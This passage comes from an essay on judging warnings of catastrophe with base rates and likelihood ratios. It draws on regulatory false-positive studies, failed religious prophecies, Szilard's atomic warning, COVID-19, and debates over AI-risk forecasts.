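In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) wanted to test an objection to the precautionary principle, the policy of acting against a suspected danger before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say the principle will lead governments to regulate many dangers that do not exist. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile a list of 88 cases that somebody had described as false positives, meaning that regulators had acted against a danger that was not real. Nearly a third of the entries cite a single 1998 booklet on "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health.

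To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they used, which they took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Only four cases qualified. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, list the verdict on every case:

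| Category | Cases | What puts a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator took action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic overlooked another harm from the same source | Nuclear power |
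| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk creates another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk was not real | Saccharin |

The four false positives were saccharin, food irradiation, the US swine flu programme of 1976 and Southern corn leaf blight. Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

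Four in 88 is less than 5%, but this is not the false-alarm rate for all warnings, because the study was about regulation and excluded every alarm on which no regulator acted. It therefore left out false alarms that officials rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. That claim began with a 1998 study of 12 children. Large studies then found no link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so the claim does not count as a regulatory false positive.

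The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem, because they make up more than a third of the list. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, an assumption that is generous to the critics, the settled cases include 28 true warnings and 15 false alarms, so 35% were false. This count leaves out the 13 cases where the critic defined the risk too narrowly or the regulator faced a trade-off. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be real dangers, the false share would fall to 20%, and if none did, it would rise to 63%.

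The list includes only cases where somebody had already accused regulators of overreacting. It leaves out warnings that everyone accepts, so none of these figures is a base rate for warnings in general. The entries also overlap. Second-hand smoke appears three times, for lung cancer, breast cancer and hearing problems.

Two of the four accepted cases are also debatable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Every known new strain had led to a major epidemic, so President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the expected epidemic never came. British researchers had found some reassuring evidence when they gave the virus to six volunteers,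 of whom only four had symptoms, all minor.

Hansen and Tickner doubt that mass vaccination was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and what was at stake. Like the asteroid warning of February 2025, the warning was true if the evidence supported the probability the experts gave, even though no epidemic followed.

Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, did great damage in the United States in 1970, and the Department of Agriculture expected it to return the next year. It did, but it caused much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. This looks more like a real danger reduced by luck than a false alarm.

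Saccharin and irradiated food are clearer examples of false alarms. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently through a mechanism that doesn't apply to people. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In 1981 a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe to eat.

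### Cox's criticism

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought testing the precautionary principle against history was an excellent idea, but in *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007) he objected to the researchers' criteria for deciding that a risk was real. By his account, they treated claimed statistical associations as proven causes, and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. They took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks from dioxin were real. According to Cox, they also counted a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of a real risk. This may refer to the benzene in Perrier water, one of the 28 risks they classed as real. The presence of benzene in the bottles doesn't show that anyone drank enough of it to matter.

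Cox argued that criteria like these could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, and that this might be why so few false positives turned up. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner refer to the exchange with Cox and concede that reading the evidence is partly subjective, so other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. They say their method is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that having so many cases makes them confident in the main result. A large number of cases protects against scattered errors, but not against criteria that consistently favor classifying risks as real, as Cox alleged these did. If just seven of the 28 risks classified as real were false alarms, the share of false alarms among the settled cases would rise from 35% to 51%.

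The acid rain case has a different weakness. A ten-year US research programme found damage in some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, but no known harm in most forests. Hansen and Tickner therefore fairly call acid rain a real risk, but a warning that it was killing forests everywhere would still have been a false alarm. A single verdict on "acid rain" covers both claims, just as a single verdict on "Y2K" covered both faulty software and the collapse of civilisation.

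### The same cases with opposite verdicts

*The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished paper, reports almost the reverse of the result for the 88 cases. Kesten Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong looked for past situations that resembled the alarm over global warming. They collected 71 suggestions from the literature and from experts, and kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast that human effects on the environment would lead to human catastrophe, and people had called for strong action. Green found none of the 26 forecasts accurate. Governments had acted in 23 cases and, in Green's judgement, had done harm in 20.

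In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the approach but disputed the scores for two cases he knew. He notes that the two researchers scored the forecast about radon gas in homes −1, which would mean that radon saves lives. Gelman, who had worked on radon for years, understood that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. The researchers also gave −1 to the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer. As far as he knew, the consensus was that wiring has no effect, so the score should have been 0.

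Hansen and Tickner classify radon as a real risk and electromagnetic fields as undecided. Mazur, like Gelman, rejects the claim about fields, at least for power lines and leukaemia. The same warning is therefore undecided in one study, false in another, and the opposite of the truth in a third.

Mazur's own cases can be disputed in the same way. Seven of the 88 entries cite Mazur's book as a source for the accusation of overreaction. Hansen and Tickner accepted none of the seven as a regulatory false positive, and they classed two of them, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks. If Mazur counted both as mistaken warnings, as the list implies, reversing those verdicts would raise the valid share of the 31 warnings from 58% to 65%.

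The way Green and Armstrong gathered their cases probably contributed to their result. They asked experts for other situations that had involved "widespread alarm", a phrase more likely to bring to mind a scare than a danger that turned out to be real. Their 26 cases also cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for calls to act, because every case had to include such a call and the list had no accurate warnings to compare with the false ones.

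### Ignored warnings that came true

Richard Clarke, one of the US officials most worried about al Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R.P. Eddy. The book studies people they call Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their cases include experts who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, the fraud of the financier Bernard Madoff, and the flooding of the Fukushima nuclear plant. In a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke described a credible Cassandra as a recognised expert who works from data and invites other experts to find a mistake, and none of them can.

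This may be good advice, but *Warnings* can't show how good, because it has no matching sample of false alarms. If experts of this kind gave 90% of the warnings that came true, the likelihood ratio would be 3 if they also gave 30% of the false alarms, but only 1 if they gave 90%. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, the book gives a little attention to failures such as Y2K and the "population bomb", a prediction of growing famine from the 1970s onwards. A list of failed prophets has a similar defect, because it leaves out the warnings that came true.

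The reviewer, a professional investor who writes as Bayesian Investor, suspects that the missing number is high, at least in finance. Thousands of people as competent as the one who was right about Citigroup are always warning about some company, and the reviewer ignores most of them because their good warnings look too much like their bad ones. Clarke and Eddy also turned their criteria into a "Cassandra Coefficient". When the reviewer applied it to the warnings about Madoff, one of the book's own cases, they received a somewhat low priority. Other warnings, including one about "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water, received "a firm 'maybe'".

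A sample of ignored warnings also can't show whether small groups of alarmed people are right more often than others, because it includes only cases where a few people saw the danger and those in charge did not. Some of the criteria describe the listeners. One example is what Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome", the reluctance to believe in a disaster that nobody involved remembers happening before. This reluctance may explain why officials dismissed a true warning, but they presumably dismiss false ones for the same reason.

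The sample also omits warnings that people heeded. Bayesian Investor mentions one that led to adequate protection for a Japanese nuclear site, and complains that the book identifies no real difference between the person who gave it and the people officials ignored, except perhaps confidence or loudness.

The chapters on dangers that still lay ahead in 2017, including AI, pandemics and gene editing, avoid part of this problem, since nobody could select those warnings for having come true. Covid-19 arrived within three years, but most of the outcomes are still unknown, and a few topics chosen by two authors are too small a sample to give a rate.

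### Using health scares as a guide to global catastrophe

Most of the hazards in these studies could do only limited harm. Gelman points out that radon and power lines might cause some cancers, while warnings about climate change involve the flooding of Bangladesh and the destruction of Miami. He thinks treating these risks as comparable trivialises the larger one, but that small risks can still teach us something about large ones, as long as the extrapolation is an explicit part of the model.

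The base rate is the hardest part to extrapolate to warnings of catastrophe, because Mazur's 58% is the share of alleged hazards that were real, and a real hazard can be minor. Of the 28 real risks on Hansen and Tickner's list, perhaps only the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming threatened the whole planet. Warnings about chemicals and drugs could therefore often be true even if warnings about the end of civilisation are very rarely true.

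Scientists can also learn much more about ordinary health hazards than about global catastrophes. They can test whether radon causes lung cancer by comparing people with high and low levels of it in their homes, but they can't compare many planets. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) note in *Apocalypse now?* that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and that we observe them only when they fail. A scientific source may therefore be weaker evidence that a warning is true when the warning concerns a global catastrophe than it was in Mazur's cases.

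The same researchers reviewed forecasts of catastrophic climate change and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. A list of apocalyptic forecasts compiled from whatever is easiest to find online will therefore include too many confident forecasts by non-scientists.

Evidence about how people give warnings should carry over to warnings of global catastrophe better than the base rate does, because journalists look for dramatic stories and campaigners look for attention whatever the subject. One way to make the extrapolation explicit is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning that none of the evidence carries over and 1 meaning that all of it does. If a scientific source multiplies the odds by 3.4 among health warnings, and half of this evidence carries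 over, the multiplier for warnings of global catastrophe is the square root of 3.4, or about 1.8. The choice of power hardly matters for hype if Mazur's estimated ratio of 1 is right, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

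## Estimating the weight of imminence, urgency, small numbers and calls to act

Of the four apocalyptic features, only small numbers can count heavily against a warning, and only in some cases. It is a bad sign if a small group has been warning of a catastrophe for decades and the accumulated evidence has not persuaded informed outsiders. Imminence, urgency and calls to act are common in both true and false warnings, so their likelihood ratios are probably not far from 1.

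Nobody has counted these features in a fair sample of warnings, so the shares in the table are judgements about catastrophe warnings that reach the public. The lowest ratio in each row divides the lowest plausible share of true warnings with the feature by the highest plausible share of false alarms with it. The highest ratio divides the highest plausible share for true warnings by the lowest for false alarms.

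| Feature | True warnings with it | False alarms with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence (a range of dates within a few decades) | 50–85% | 75–95% | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Urgency | 70–90% | 80–95% | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Call to act | 80–95% | 85–95% | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Few people alarmed, soon after the first warning | 80–95% | 90–98% | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Still few informed people alarmed, after decades of new evidence | 10–40% | 70–90% | 0.1 to 0.6 |

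As with Briggs's near-zero weight, a feature can justify a large discount only if it is rare among true warnings. A critic who thinks urgency should cut the odds that a warning is true by nine-tenths must believe that at most one true warning in ten is urgent.

### Four warnings coded on every feature

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard and two fellow refugees persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. Einstein (1939) wrote in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* that physicists could almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in uranium "in the immediate future". He was less sure about bombs, which he called conceivable but possibly too heavy for aircraft. He asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action", and proposed a go-between for the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and money for experiments. He was right that such bombs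 were possible, and six years later the United States dropped two on Japan. Germany, whose programme the refugees feared most, never came close to building one, but in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb.

The warnings about COVID-19 in January and February 2020 were also true. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters that the virus would spread in the country and that only the timing was uncertain. She asked schools, businesses and families to prepare.

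Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were famines, but nothing on that scale. Some people credit the new wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution with averting the disaster, but that doesn't excuse the prediction, because Ehrlich wrote that it was already too late for any crash programme to prevent the deaths. He nevertheless called for immediate population control to prevent something worse.

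The Millerites were followers of William Miller, a self-taught American preacher who calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. *America's Advents* (Ryrie, 2017) reports that people took little notice of Miller until 1839, when Joshua Himes, a gifted publicist, joined him. The movement put out about four million copies of its publications in four years and won tens of thousands of believers, though many ministers ridiculed it. In 1844 another preacher, Samuel Snow, fixed the date as 22 October.

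| Warning | Verdict | Imminence | Urgency | Few people alarmed | Call to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard on atomic weapons, 1939 | True | Yes, but no date | Yes, with hedges | Yes | Yes: ore, money and a go-between |
| COVID-19, January and February 2020 | True | Yes: weeks or months | Yes | Doubtful: health agencies were alarmed, most of the public was not | Yes: prepare for disruption |
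| Ehrlich on famine, 1968 | False alarm | Yes: the 1970s | Yes | Doubtful: many officials shared the worry | Yes: control population growth |
| The Millerites, 1844 | False alarm | Yes: a fixed day | Yes | Yes | Yes: repent |

The four cases were chosen to illustrate the method and can't be used to estimate likelihood ratios. All four warnings described an imminent danger, expressed urgency and called for action, which would make the likelihood ratio for each of these features exactly 1. But these warnings are famous, and one that placed the danger two centuries away and called for no action would probably not have become famous.

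With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the two doubtful entries. If few people were alarmed about COVID-19 but many about famine, both true warnings and only one of the two false alarms have the feature, so its ratio is 2. Reversing those two entries makes it 0.5. A researcher with a large sample would need a written rule for such cases, such as counting only people with relevant training, and would have to specify the day on which to count them, since even a week could matter for COVID-19.

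### Imminence and missed dates

The precision of a predicted date matters more than how near the danger is. Real dangers rarely have a precise date unless a mechanism sets it, such as the orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4 or the two-digit years behind Y2K. William Miller based his date for the Second Coming on a verse in the Book of Daniel about 2,300 days, which he read as years and counted from a 457 BC order to rebuild Jerusalem. Suppose that one in ten false alarms has a date with no physical basis, but only one in 200 true warnings does. The likelihood ratio for such a date is then 1/20, even before the date arrives.

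A range of dates is much weaker evidence, and there are reasons to expect one in both real warnings and false alarms. Some real dangers become visible only when they are close. Nobody could have warned about COVID-19 in particular ten years ahead. Others, such as climate change, develop slowly, and people may honestly warn that the worst is a century away. People who raise false alarms also have more to gain from a near date, because it attracts attention. Himes admitted that the October prophecy had made a deeper impression on believers than the earlier predictions for 1843. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that the media's bias in covering climate forecasts is against uncertainty, not against science. If so, the public hears too many exact dates and too few ranges.

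When a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, the prediction has failed, and the method behind it usually deserves little further trust. The odds that there is any danger may fall much less, because a quiet period is strong evidence only against a danger that would probably have struck by then.

As time passes without a catastrophe, the danger can also become less likely overall but more likely to strike soon. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains this with a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the puzzle by adding two imaginary drawers for the 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else, which makes ten equally likely places. After you search four of the desk's drawers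 and find nothing, six places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

The same arithmetic applies to someone who gives an 80% chance that a disaster will strike in one of the next eight years, with each year equally likely. After four quiet years this person should be less convinced that the disaster is coming and more worried about the year ahead. That may look like a prophet's stubbornness, but both changes are correct. For a starting probability *p* and *n* equally likely intervals, the probabilities after *i* quiet ones are:

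Disaster in any remaining interval = *p*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *ip*)

Disaster in the next interval = *p* / (*n* − *ip*)

### Dangers that grow

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticised the coffee argument, defends people who warn repeatedly. His example is a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

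The doctor said that 100 mg might kill, not that it would, and each safe dose left the larger ones untested. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake when they mock AI safety advocates for worrying about earlier, smaller models that turned out to be harmless.

How much the safe doses should reassure the patient depends on what one believed at the start. Suppose there are ten steps, each a larger dose or a more capable machine, and the first five have passed without harm:

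| Belief before the first step | Chance of harm at any step, before → after five safe steps | Chance of harm at the first step → at the sixth, after five safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is certain, and each step is equally likely to cause it | 100% → 100% | 10% → 20% |
| Harm has even odds, and each step is equally likely to cause it | 50% → 33% | 5% → 7% |
| Harm has even odds, and each step is twice as likely to cause it as the one before | 50% → 49% | 0.05% → 1.6% |

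Alexander's argument works best when the danger grows steeply, as in the last row. The early steps were unlikely to do harm, so getting through them is almost no evidence that later ones are safe. When the danger is spread evenly over the steps, five safe ones lower the chance of harm considerably, though even then the next step is slightly riskier than the first.

In his examples, harm is also certain if the trend continues, which a critic need not grant for AI. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so a patient who keeps raising the dose will eventually be harmed. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, meaning able to do things like hack important systems or help terrorists. That is easy to accept, but it doesn't follow that AI will cause a global catastrophe at some level of ability. The second or third row is a better starting point for someone who thinks such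 a catastrophe may never happen, however capable AI becomes.

When the risk is roughly constant, each quiet year is further evidence against the warning. The World Health Organization warned in 2004 that bird flu could kill millions of people. MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023), in *Health Scares*, give a global toll of 457 deaths by 2023 and class the warning as a health scare. Suppose, for illustration, that a real danger would have had a 2% chance each year of causing a disastrous pandemic. The probability of 19 quiet years would then be 68%, which would lower the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 41%. That is a sizeable fall, but it isn't a refutation. MacKrill and colleagues also acknowledge that successful prevention can help make a warning look like a scare later.

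Failed warnings should lower trust in the speaker at a different rate from the estimated danger. Alexander imagines a pundit called Penny Panic who warns before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. If democracy survives three terms, she should lose little trust if she put the chance at 2% each time, and nearly all of it if she put it at 98%. People who stop trusting her should return to what they believed before she spoke. Similarly, a pundit who wrongly announced that Fidel Castro was about to die gave nobody a reason to expect Castro to live longer than other men his age.

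### Revised dates

Miller first predicted a year, then under pressure narrowed it to the twelve months from 21 March 1843. When these ended he conceded that "we should consider how fallible we are". Snow then announced that he had found the error in Miller's calculation, but his new date, 22 October 1844, also passed. Hiram Edson, a believer, explained that Miller's followers had the right date but the wrong place, because Christ had entered an inner sanctuary in heaven that day, a claim that no observation could refute. Charles Taze Russell, whose followers became the Jehovah's Witnesses, calculated a new date of 1914, which his successor reinterpreted as the beginning of the end. A further prediction for 1925 also failed.

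Given this history, people naturally treat a revised date as the mark of a false prophet, and the best-known study of the subject seemed to confirm that view. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the believers first. Martin sent her followers outside to meet the saucers several times while they waited, but none came. Early on the 21st she received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. The book reports that the committed believers kept their faith and began trying much harder to win converts.

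Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used the researchers' newly unsealed notes to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the date and dissolved afterwards. Martin then told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically. Her followers later filled 24 volumes with her teachings, none of which defends the prediction. Kelly also found that Riecken, a psychologist whom the group revered, had influenced the most famous revision. He scoffed at Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. She wrote the message that cancelled the flood only after he came back and declared that his doubts were gone.

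Religious scholars such as J. Gordon Melton had concluded from other cases that groups generally survive a failed prophecy, because they are built around much more than a single prediction. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replied that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that scholars had overlooked this because surviving groups are easier to find. Kelly says that of five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and one is impossible to trace. Kelly accepts that groups relying on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible do better than those relying on a leader's revelations, which may help explain why the Adventists and the Witnesses survived.

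If Kelly is right, continuing to warn after a missed date is less typical of false alarms than people thought, so it is weaker evidence against a warning. Suppose that 60% of true warners whose first date passes give a new one, since the danger is still there. If 90% of false prophets do the same, the likelihood ratio in favor of a true warning is 2/3. If only 30% do, because most of their groups collapse, it is 2. These percentages are invented, and scientists who miss a date may not behave like religious groups, but a few famous groups that survived a failed prophecy can't show that a revised date is strong evidence against a warning.

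The reason for a revision is better evidence than the revision itself. Astronomers changed the odds for 2024 YR4 because they had new observations, while Edson changed the meaning of the prophecy only because the day had passed. A later date isn't always suspicious. Someone who thinks a disaster is equally likely in each of the next 50 years expects it, on average, in 25 years. After ten quiet years, they should expect it 30 years from the original starting point, five years later than before, even though their theory hasn't changed. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have instead moved earlier, from mid-century towards the near term over five years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

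### Urgency and calls to act

Someone who believes that a danger is near and preventable will tell others to act quickly, whether or not the belief is correct. The Millerites were sincere. Some gave everything they had to pay for publicity, others left their crops unharvested, and on 16 October 1844 their newspaper announced that it had made no plans for the next week's issue. Their urgency was good evidence that they believed the prophecy but almost no evidence about whether it was true.

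People can also be urgent about a danger they consider unlikely. When Szilard and Enrico Fermi first discussed chain reactions in 1939, Fermi called them a remote possibility. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard and Fermi both thought of themselves as conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Someone who heard only Szilard's urgency could easily have mistaken it for certainty.

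The main objection is that groups gain members and money by saying time is short, so they may keep saying it regardless of the evidence. Miller preached for eight years to little effect before Himes brought in newspapers, fundraising and a tent for more than 4,000 people. Even if nobody is dishonest, the public will hear more from urgent groups than from calm ones.

This should make urgency somewhat more common among the false alarms that people hear about. True warnings can also get attention through their evidence. Suppose that 70 of 100 true warnings and 70 of 100 false alarms are urgent, and that every true warning and every urgent false alarm reaches the public, but only half of the 30 calm false alarms do. Then 70 of the 85 false alarms that people hear about, or 82%, are urgent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1 to 0.85. Fraud has a similarly limited effect. If a third of false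 alarms came from people who always faked urgency for profit, and 80% of all other warnings, true or false, were urgent, the ratio would be 0.92.

These figures would be much lower only if many true warnings lacked urgency. Many may, since scientists often report a hazard in a journal and leave the conclusions to others. But warnings of catastrophe are less likely to lack urgency, and Mazur's finding that promoted health warnings were about as likely to be valid as others doesn't suggest a large effect.

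Urgency that never ends counts more against a warning than urgency alone. A near deadline can attract converts, but missing it hurts the group. Kelly cites two studies which found that missed dates reduced recruitment by Jehovah's Witnesses, and Ryrie describes the movement as at its lowest point after 1925. For most of the decades that followed, its leaders gave no official date, but said the new world would come before the generation that saw 1914 died out. In 1995 they redefined "generation". A group that benefits from alarm has good reason to prefer a deadline that is always near but never arrives. A person who warns of a real danger may also have to keep warning for decades, but should be able to point to something that has changed in the meantime.

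Calls to act should count even less against a warning, because nearly everyone who warns of a preventable disaster wants someone to prevent it. Asking for money shouldn't count for much either. Einstein asked for funds, and the government's first contribution, $6,000 for the work at Columbia University, was far less than Szilard thought necessary.

How the money would be used may be more informative. Szilard wanted experiments that could have shown a chain reaction to be impossible, which would have ended the alarm. The Millerites' gifts paid for more publicity, which could spread the prophecy but not test it. A call for research that could prove the caller wrong should probably have a ratio above 1, since people who suspect that their own alarm is false have little reason to pay for the test. A call that benefits the group equally whether or not the danger is real should have a ratio somewhat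 below 1. Recording only whether a warning includes a call to act would miss this difference.

### Small numbers and growing ones

Having few supporters can be weak evidence against a catastrophe claim even if most fringe claims are false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new claims are true, and that almost all of the claims have few supporters at first, including 45 of the true ones (90%) and 912 of the 950 false ones (96%). Of the 957 fringe claims, more than 95% are false, but this is mainly because 95% of all the claims are false. Learning that a claim has few supporters lowers the probability that it is true only from 5% to 4.7%, a likelihood ratio of 0.94.

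True warnings start with few supporters because somebody has to notice a danger first. *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, gives two examples from Richard Clarke, who co-wrote *Warnings*. Ivor van Heerden, who modelled hurricane floods at Louisiana State University, concluded that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a storm as strong as the one that struck in 2005. James Hansen of NASA published his first major paper on climate change in 1981, and his testimony to Congress in 1988 still seemed radical. Like the cases in the book, these examples can't show how often lone experts are right.

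The ratio for having only a few informed supporters falls as evidence accumulates, because a true warning should gradually win over people who understand the subject and had no prior commitment to the alarm. Suppose that after ten years of new evidence, 50% of true warnings and 90% of false alarms still have only a few informed supporters. The ratio is then 0.56, down from 0.94 at the start. After thirty years the shares might be 20% and 85%, for a ratio of 0.24. On the ten-year figures, 50% of true warnings but only 10% of false alarms have persuaded many informed outsiders, so winning them over multiplies the odds that a warning is true by 5.

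Hansen's early warning passed this test as the climate warmed and other scientists came to agree. His later prediction, that the sea will rise much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects, has to pass the same test. His record is a reason to consider the new claim, but accepting his early warning did not commit other scientists to this one.

Growth in belief among the general public is much weaker evidence. Miller won tens of thousands of followers in a few years but did not persuade most ministers, who knew the Bible best. MacKrill and colleagues report that when a British local newspaper ran negative coverage of the MMR vaccine, vaccination in its area fell by almost 14%, and that false news spread faster and further on Twitter than true news. In one experiment, highly anxious people who had watched a documentary about the dangers of Wi-Fi were more likely to report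 symptoms after exposure to a sham signal. So a rising number of believers, or of people who say the danger has already harmed them, may mean only that the alarm has spread.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they have a reason to display it. Rode and Fischbeck argue that many climate scientists want to appear unanimous, and that this may make a catastrophe sound more serious while undermining the scientists' credibility. Expert agreement is also weaker evidence if the people who choose to study a danger are mostly those who already fear it, because the number of alarmed specialists will then grow whether or not the evidence does. Alarm among former sceptics and converts from neighbouring fields is more informative.

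Some true warnings fail the test because outsiders never see the evidence, or see it too late. Fermi, who was doing the experiments, took about two years to believe a bomb was possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret from Germany, and that secrecy also made it harder for anyone else to check the warning. With COVID-19, informed opinion changed within weeks because new cases appeared every day. A warning about a danger that leaves few traces before it strikes could stay unpopular for thirty years and still have a ratio close to the 0.94 it started with. The number of years matters only as a rough guide to how much relevant evidence has appeared and how many people could examine it.

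## Combining the features without counting evidence twice

A warning may predict an imminent catastrophe, convey urgency, come from a small group and call for action. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for these four features would overstate the evidence against the warning, because three of the features usually have the same cause.

### Four features or one package

Suppose that each of the four features appears in 60% of true warnings and 90% of false alarms, a likelihood ratio of 2/3. If the features occur independently within each group, all four appear in 13% of true warnings (0.6 to the fourth power) and 66% of false alarms. The combined ratio is 0.20, which lowers a prior probability of 50% to 16%. If the features always occur together, all four appear in 60% of true warnings and 90% of false alarms. The combined ratio is then still 2/3, and the probability falls only to 40%.

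The separate shares are compatible with even more extreme answers. If every true warning lacks at least one feature, a warning with all four must be a false alarm. If instead the features always occur together in true warnings, while 40% of false alarms lack exactly one, then 60% of each group has all four and the combined ratio is 1. To find out which answer is right, we have to count how often the features occur together, separately for true warnings and false alarms.

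Multiplying ratios carelessly can turn a list of mild suspicions into near-certainty. MIRI counted eleven objections in Cegłowski's talk that take the outside view of AI risk, such as its grandiosity and its appeal to would-be heroes. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2/3, multiplying all eleven would give 0.012, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 1%. That is close to Briggs's verdict. But several of the objections describe consequences of one belief. Someone who expects superintelligence will think that a great deal is at stake, and may well expect immortality and the colonisation of the galaxy too. Cegłowski says in the talk, published on Idle Words, that anyone persuaded of AI risk must adopt "an entire basket" of such beliefs. If so, those beliefs together should count as roughly one piece of evidence. MIRI replies that a person can take alignment seriously and still think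 molecular nanotechnology is unfeasible, and a critic can hardly count belief in nanotechnology against someone who doesn't hold it.

The apocalyptic features have a similar common cause. As with the Millerites, belief that a preventable disaster is near produces both the urgency and the calls to act, so these add little once we know what the speaker believes. The group's small size depends on how other people respond, so it should count as mostly separate evidence, although a group that nobody heeds may also become louder.

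### The chain rule for dependent evidence

The correct way to combine two features, A and B, is to multiply the ratio for A by the ratio for B among warnings that already have A:

P(A and B | T) / P(A and B | not T) = [P(A | T) / P(A | not T)] × [P(B | A and T) / P(B | A and not T)]

More features can follow in the same way, each with a ratio that takes the earlier ones into account. The order makes no difference to the final result. For imminence and urgency, imagine 100 true warnings and 100 false alarms, divided as follows:

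| Features of the warning | True warnings | False alarms | Probability that such a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent and urgent | 54 | 84 | 39% |
| Imminent only | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Urgent only | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Neither | 34 | 4 | 89% |

Imminence and urgency each appear in 60 true warnings and 90 false alarms, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 on its own. Among the imminent warnings, 54 of the 60 true ones (90%) and 84 of the 90 false ones (93%) are also urgent, so the likelihood ratio for urgency given imminence is 0.96. Multiplying 2/3 by 0.96 gives 0.64, which lowers the probability that the warning is true from 50% to 39%. Imminence alone would have lowered it to 40%. Someone who multiplied 2/3 by 2/3 would get a probability of 31%.

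The table also shows why a warning with only some of the features should be assessed separately from one that has them all. MIRI's 2017 case for starting early, which did not claim that advanced AI was near, belongs in the third row, where the features cancel out on these invented figures.

### When the argument makes the impression redundant

One piece of evidence can make another redundant. If a friend reads a thermometer and tells you that a child has a fever, the report is good evidence. Once you have read the thermometer yourself, the report adds nothing. The reading screens off the report, meaning that P(T | A and B) = P(T | A), where T is the claim that the child has a fever, A is the reading, and B is the report.

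Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule that argument screens off authority has the same structure. A true claim tends to leave evidence, and the evidence persuades experts, so an expert's opinion suggests that good evidence exists. But a reader who has understood the evidence learns little more from the opinion. MIRI relied on the same rule when it discounted cranky appearances.

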